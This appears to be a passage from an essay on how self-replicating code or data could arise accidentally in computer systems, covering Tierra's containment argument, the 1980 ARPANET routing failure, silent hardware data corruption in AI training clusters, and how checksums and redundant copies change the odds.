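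A spreading replicator would leave duplicated text behind, just as it makes a soup easier to compress. But agents built on the same few models, with similar instructions, would also write similar posts without copying one another. To tell replication from this similarity, a researcher would have to show that reading a passage makes an agent more likely to repeat it, and that agents who read the repeated passage repeat it in turn.

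### Ray's argument that Tierra could not leak

Tierra's programs run on a simulated computer, and Ray (1995), in *The Virtual Computer*, gives three reasons for avoiding the machine code of real ones. Evolving machine code might turn into viruses or worms that are hard to eradicate because they keep changing. Programs tied to one kind of hardware would become obsolete along with it. And real machine languages are "brittle", in that almost none of the possible programs work and almost any mutation is fatal. Ray noted that this last reason might make the other two irrelevant.

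Part of the brittleness comes from the numbers inside instructions. Ray calculated that some versions of Redcode, the language of Core War, have about 10^11 instructions when their addresses are counted, though they appear to have only ten. Tierra has 32 because its instructions contain no numbers. A Redcode instruction therefore takes up to 37 bits to specify, while a Tierran one takes 5.

Later experiments suggest that Ray overestimated how brittle machine code is. Replicators arose in the machine code of two real processors, the Z80 and the 8080. The emulators made this easier, for example by wrapping the Z80's addresses, so the environment a program runs in may matter as much as its language.

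Ray's main argument, which does not depend on brittleness, is that Tierra's programs are no more likely to work on a real computer than a Mac program is to run on an IBM PC (Ray 1995, *Containment*). Nobody has built Tierra's processor in hardware, so the programs can run only inside the simulation, and to a real computer they are data. Ray (1996) called this "absolute security".

The argument is right that a replicator depends heavily on its language. If a PC processor ran the BFF loop `[{.>]` as machine code, the five bytes would take a number off the stack, make a conditional jump and take another number off the stack, without copying anything.

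### What would have to fail?

For a replicator to escape and keep replicating, three things would have to happen. A flaw in the simulator or a hardware fault would have to let some of its bytes into memory or files outside the simulator. Something there would have to run those bytes as a program. And the bytes would have to work as a replicator in the outside machine's language, which is not the language they evolved in.

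Evolution inside the soup gives a program no practice at replicating outside it, so this last step is a blind search. If bytes leak out and run L times, and a replicator in the outside language needs I bits, the expected number of escapes is

L × 2^(−I).

The fork bomb is seven bytes long, so I is at most 56, and about 7 × 10^16 such leaks should be enough to release one. It fits easily in the 28 spare bytes of an LDIR copier. A simulator that leaked only a few thousand times before someone repaired it would be very unlikely to release a fork bomb.

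Selection could make leaks more frequent, however. In the Z80 soups, some programs evolved to tell the test from an interaction by checking a register that the experimenters had not intended as a signal. If a flaw let programs write outside their own block and also helped them overwrite more neighbours, selection would favour programs that used it. Leaks would then increase as those programs spread, even though the programs gained nothing from what lay outside.

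Ray expected containment to work on a network as well. He proposed a version of Tierra that would run on many machines at once, with programs moving between them. The simulation software would carry all the traffic and would not itself evolve. He planned hard limits on how much each program could send, and considered charging programs for network use if the traffic became too heavy. Sun Microsystems hired a security expert, Tsutomu Shimomura, to review the project.

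In *Containment*, Ray compared this arrangement to email. He argued that people can't be controlled and are sometimes malicious, yet their messages cause no trouble on the network because the messages are only data.

That comparison was unsafe even in 1995. In 1988, the Morris worm spread across the internet partly through a debugging feature in a widely used mail program that let messages carry commands. It also sent another program more input than there was room for, and the excess overwrote the program's memory and ran as code. Later worms spread as email attachments that people opened. People designed all of these worms to exploit particular weaknesses. They show that data can become code when software has a flaw, but not that random data would exploit the flaw.

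Tierra's isolation also depends on nobody using its language for anything else. Much ordinary software runs on virtual machines, such as Java's and those in web browsers, that are installed on billions of devices. A replicator that arose in one of their languages would not need translating into another language to spread, though it would still have to get past checks on its code and limits on what it can access. Agents that read English also share a language, so a text that copies itself can pass between them even if the software has no flaws.

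In such cases, protection has to come from limits on access. Hintze ran the Python replicators without a network connection, prevented them from starting other processes, and let them write only to their own directories.

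## Can hardware faults produce a replicator, and how far does error correction prevent it?

Hardware faults have set off unintended copying in a working system at least once. On 27 October 1980, the ARPANET, the research network from which the internet grew, became unusable for several hours because its machines kept passing the same three messages to one another. Rosen (1981), in *Vulnerabilities of Network Control Protocols*, traces the failure to probably just two dropped bits.

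### The ARPANET failure of 1980

Each ARPANET site connected to the network through an IMP, a small computer that passed messages on for its neighbours. Each IMP sent out an update between one and twelve times a minute, listing its working lines and the delay on each. Its neighbours passed the update on to all their own neighbours, and it normally reached the whole network in about a tenth of a second.

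To keep old updates from circulating, each one carried a sequence number from 0 to 63, which went up by 1 each time and returned to 0 after 63. An IMP remembered the number of the last update it had accepted from every other IMP. It accepted and passed on a new arrival only if the arrival was later, and threw it away otherwise. Because the numbers wrapped round, "later" could not simply mean "larger". Update n counted as later than update m if

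n > m and n − m ≤ 32, or n < m and m − n > 32.

When engineers examined the memory of several IMPs during the failure, they found nearly all the message space filled with updates from one machine, IMP 50, which was not on the network at the time. The updates had only three sequence numbers and were queued in the order 8, 40, 44, 8, 40, 44. Under the rule, 40 is later than 8, 44 is later than 40, and 8 is later than 44. An IMP that held any of the three therefore accepted the next one, sent it to all its neighbours, and was then ready to accept the one after that.

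In binary, 44 is 101100, 40 is 101000 and 8 is 001000. Changing a single 1 to 0 turns 44 into 40, and changing another turns 40 into 8. The three updates were otherwise identical. Rosen infers that IMP 50 had sent only update 44, and that a faulty machine had produced the other two by dropping bits. IMP 50 had been malfunctioning just before the failure, and its neighbour, IMP 29, was dropping bits.

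Each message carried a checksum, a number calculated from the contents that the receiver calculates again and compares. The checksum would have caught a bit dropped on the way, but when an IMP had to resend an update, it built a new message from tables in its memory that nothing checked. If a bit had dropped there, the new message contained the wrong sequence number and a checksum that matched it. The designers thought a problem that came up about once a year didn't justify checking the tables constantly. The hardware also had a parity check that could detect a single dropped bit, but the operators had turned it off because most of its alarms were false and each one stopped the machine until someone went to the site.

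Restarting a single IMP did not help, because its neighbours sent the three updates straight back. Within an hour the engineers had found a remedy, a patch that made every IMP ignore updates from IMP 50. Sending out a patch normally took minutes, but this one took three or four hours because the engineers could reach the IMPs only through the failing network. Rosen notes that restarting all the IMPs simultaneously would have ended the problem immediately.

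### Were the updates replicators?

The three updates spread like replicators. Their copies multiplied until they crowded out other work, and they came back to any machine that someone had cleared. A single update could not have done this, because it reaches each IMP once and then stops. Each of the three spread by replacing another, so together they kept going, a little like Lincoln and Joyce's RNA molecules, which replicate one another.

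But the updates were not programs and contained no instructions for copying. The routing software copied them as it copied every other update, and the dropped bits only kept the copying from stopping. The updates could not evolve either, because the software treated all accepted updates alike and no change to their contents would have made them copy faster.

Two dropped bits were enough to produce a replicator on the ARPANET, partly because its designers had already built a system that copied messages to every neighbour. By comparison, random changes alone take about 300 million byte replacements to produce a replicator in BFF.

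Rosen's fix changed "≤ 32" to "< 32" in the rule, so that neither 8 nor 40 counts as later than the other and the cycle breaks. The new rule also prevents every other cycle of three in which, as here, the first number loses bits to make the second and the second loses more to make the third. To form such a cycle, the first and third numbers would have to differ by more than 32, so one step would have to drop the bit worth 32, and that step would be too large for the new rule.

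The fix does much less against other errors. If two copies of update 35 lost different bits and became 33 and 2, the three updates would still replace one another endlessly. Of all possible sets of three sequence numbers, about 26% form a cycle under the old rule and about 24% under the new one. Rosen called the fix simple and conservative and did not promise that it would prevent related problems.

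### A value that spreads through a computing cluster

Something similar can happen when a company trains a large AI model. Meta (2025) describes how a computing error can produce a NaN ("not a number"), the value a processor uses for an undefined result, such as zero divided by zero. Almost any calculation that includes a NaN gives another NaN. Thousands of processors combine their results after each training step, so a single NaN can spread to all of them and stop the job.

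In the common 32-bit format for numbers, about one random pattern in 256 is a NaN, and a single flipped bit can turn many ordinary numbers into one. For example, flipping the top exponent bit turns 1.5 into a NaN. Like the ARPANET updates, a NaN contains no instructions and spreads only because of how the system treats it.

Meta's engineers look for the faulty processor by repeating short training runs on smaller and smaller parts of the cluster, then restart from a saved copy of the model. They cannot always find the processor this way, because the error may not happen again.

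### Accidental variants of computer viruses

Random damage has also produced new variants of self-replicating programs. *Darwin Inside the Machines* (Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami, 2011) reports several confirmed cases in which corruption of a computer virus created a variant that security software no longer recognised. In one family, the damage hit code that replication did not need, so the virus kept spreading.

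A bug in Microsoft Word also created thousands of variants by randomly corrupting viruses written as macros, the small scripts that documents can contain. Many of the corrupted lines did not stop the viruses from running, because their writers had programmed them to continue after errors. A variant could still replicate if the one command that made the copy was intact.

Only a small part of each virus was essential, as with the Z80's block-copy replicators. In all of these cases, though, a person had written the original replicator and the damage turned it into another one, so they provide no evidence about how often damage turns an ordinary program into a replicator.

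The variants also changed the viruses' appearance but not their behavior. Iliopoulos and colleagues knew of no virus that had evolved new functions, and LaBar and colleagues cite computer viruses as an apparent counterexample to the idea that anything that replicates can evolve.

The usual explanation is that machine code is brittle, as Ray argued. According to Iliopoulos and colleagues, from several per cent to several tens of per cent of random changes to a program in an artificial-life system leave it working, compared with only a fraction of a per cent for the machine code of ordinary PCs. They add that evolution works best if 10% to 40% of changes do no harm. If 30% of changes are harmless, a lineage has about one chance in 400 of surviving five changes in a row. At 0.5%, the chance is about one in 300 billion. A lineage in machine code could still survive if it made enough copies, but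 it would lose nearly all its altered offspring.

This explanation fits binary code better than it fits macros, because thousands of altered copies of macros existed and many still worked. Those variants may instead have failed to evolve because people kept removing them and because faults in a word processor don't tend to produce useful new code.

### How often does hardware make mistakes?

Bits in computer memory occasionally flip, for instance when radiation strikes a chip. Most large data centres use memory that stores extra bits with each word, so the hardware can correct a single wrong bit and detect some larger errors. Silent data corruption is now the harder problem. It occurs when a defective processor gives a wrong result and the program finishes without any sign of an error.

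Meta reports that engineers had reduced bit flips from radiation and similar causes to about one fault per million devices, but that silent corruption now affects about one device in a thousand. Meta does not state the period either figure covers.

*Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 1,000 of every million processors in Google's data centres silently corrupt data. Across 11 types of machine, the rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million, and newer generations did no better than older ones. The paper treats these figures as lower bounds because the tests miss some defects. Google's tests before deployment found only 12% of the defective machines of one common type.

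These processors also give wrong results often. The typical defective one gave 820,000 per billion hours of testing, about one every seven weeks. Defective AI processors running real training jobs gave slightly more, at 916,000.

If a thousandth of all AI processors are defective, that rate is about one silent error per 1.1 million processor-hours. Meta's training runs had a roughly similar rate. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites Meta's report that a run on 16,000 processors had a hardware failure about every 2.78 hours, and that silent corruption caused 1.4% of these failures. That is one silent error about every eight days, or one per 3.2 million processor-hours. This threefold difference is small for two companies with different hardware and different ways of counting, and Meta could count only the errors that somebody noticed.

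Zheng and colleagues studied 23 defective graphics processors from the clusters of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Error-correcting memory did not prevent the silent errors, because they arose in the calculating circuits. Only about a quarter of them showed up before the processors went into service, and 40% appeared after about a year. When the engineers repeated the calculation that had revealed the error, some processors got it wrong every time and others only once in about 100 million attempts. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective processors.

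The true rate of silent errors may be higher than all these figures suggest. The specialist blog Computer Architecture Today calls measuring the rate a contradiction in terms, because nobody can count errors that leave no trace.

Hardware errors today are still far too rare to build a replicator by themselves. If 1,000 processors in a fleet of a million were defective and each made a mistake every seven weeks, the fleet would make about 20 mistakes a day. If every mistake were a random byte replacement in a BFF soup, the 300 million replacements needed for one replicator would take about 40,000 years.

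Hardware errors are also much less useful than random bytes for finding a replicator. A defective processor tends to repeat the same errors in the same operations, so they are not independent trials. Most errors corrupt numerical data rather than programs.

### What a checksum does to the odds

A galaxy's computers would make enough errors to matter if nothing caught them. At today's power use of about a kilowatt per processor, the Milky Way's 10^37 watts of starlight would power 10^34 processors. At Google's error rate, they would make about 7 × 10^41 silent errors in 10 billion years.

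A checksum can lower that number very quickly. If a random corruption replaces a block of data, the new block matches an old checksum of k bits with probability

2^(−k).

Each extra checksum bit halves the number of corruptions that go undetected. The table applies this to the galaxy's 7 × 10^41 mistakes. The last column divides the undetected ones by 300 million, as if each were a random byte replacement in a BFF soup.

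| Length of checksum | Share of random corruptions missed | Undetected in 10 billion years | BFF replicators these could produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | 7 × 10^41 | 2 × 10^33 |
| 32 bits | 1 in 4 × 10^9 | 2 × 10^32 | 6 × 10^23 |
| 64 bits | 1 in 2 × 10^19 | 4 × 10^22 | 10^14 |
| 128 bits | 1 in 3 × 10^38 | 2,000 | 0.000007 |
| 256 bits | 1 in 10^77 | 6 × 10^−36 | 2 × 10^−44 |

The expected number of replicators falls below 1 when the checksum is about 111 bits long. The 32-bit checksums common in network equipment would be far too short for a galaxy's computing. A machine that made ten million times as many errors would need only 23 more bits to be equally safe.

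Even if each of the 10^77 bit erasures that the galaxy's starlight could power corrupted a separate block of data, a 256-bit checksum would miss only about one corruption in the galaxy's whole history.

The table greatly overstates how many replicators would appear, because it assumes that every undetected mistake lands among BFF programs that other programs can rewrite, and in designed computing very few would. But it also assumes that a check covers every mistake and that each corruption is random. A short checksum always catches some simple errors, such as a single flipped bit, but may miss certain others every time. Longer checksums of the kind used in signed code have no known blind spots of this sort.

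### The argument that a digital system could last for billions of years

A checksum only detects an error. Repairing it requires an intact copy elsewhere, and here too the protection grows exponentially, this time with the number of copies. If each copy of a file had a one in 1,000 chance of failing each day, which is far worse than real storage, and the system checked and repaired every copy daily, three copies would all fail on the same day about once in 2.7 million years. Each further copy would multiply that time by 1,000. With ten copies, the chance of losing the file in 10 billion years would be about 4 in 10^18.

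In *AGI and lock-in* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman use this property of digital information to argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can, could make a future society extremely stable. They argue that people could use AGI to store a detailed description of almost any set of values, preserve it perfectly, and build institutions of AI systems that pursue those values for millions and plausibly trillions of years. Human institutions drift because each generation interprets the rules a little differently from the last. A digital institution could consult the original description, correct any errors in its copies, and keep them far enough apart that no local disaster would destroy them all.

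In their view, only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action by intelligent beings could interrupt such an institution. A chance replicator would at first be neither, so if the argument is right, error correction must also be able to stop replicators from appearing and spreading.

The calculation for ten copies holds only if they fail independently. Storing them in different places protects against fires and broken disks, but not against a fault that all the copies share.

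### Errors that redundancy does not remove

A design fault is the same in every copy. All the IMPs on the ARPANET used the same rule for deciding which update was later, so the cycle could run through all of them, and adding more IMPs would have given the three updates more machines to spread to. If three computers vote on an answer and all run the same faulty program, they can agree on a wrong answer. Giving each computer a differently designed program would help only to the extent that the designers made different mistakes.

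Checksums also cannot detect a mistake made before they are computed. If a defective processor adds two numbers wrongly and then computes a 256-bit checksum of the result, the checksum is valid and will protect the wrong result from then on. The ARPANET's tables had this problem because the IMP calculated a new checksum for the damaged sequence number.

A mistake can also get into the copies that a system relies on for repair. Engineers training an AI model regularly save its state so that they can go back to it. Zheng and colleagues estimate that a processor whose errors show up in only one run in 10,000 could spoil ten or more of these saved states before anyone found it. Even perfect error correction in storage would not repair them, because they were already wrong when they were saved.

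The remedy for a calculation error is to repeat the calculation on different hardware. Zheng and colleagues' system does this only after something has gone wrong. It splits the cluster in half, gives both halves the same data, and compares summaries of their results at several points. The comparison adds about 3% to the running time. The results must match to the last bit, so the engineers had to keep constant some details that normally vary between runs, such as the order in which processors add up numbers. The system has dealt with 40 cases of silent corruption so far.

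Repeating every calculation would at least double the computing required. Mitra and colleagues say that safety-critical systems often rely on such redundancy, but that in ordinary processors it would use a great deal of energy, time and chip area. A galactic civilisation might repeat only its most important calculations, leaving most of the rest with whatever errors its processors made.

Repeating a computation exactly and comparing the results also cannot detect a replicator that arises without any error. Replicators take over BFF soups even when there is no noise, so they could do the same on perfectly reliable hardware. Two machines running the same noiseless soup from the same starting bytes would produce the same replicator at the same step, so their results would match.

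Once a replicator exists, error correction helps it. Hardware that corrects errors removes the error threshold and keeps the replicator's copies exact as long as it doesn't damage itself. On the ARPANET, checksums discarded updates damaged in transit but let the three rogue updates through intact.
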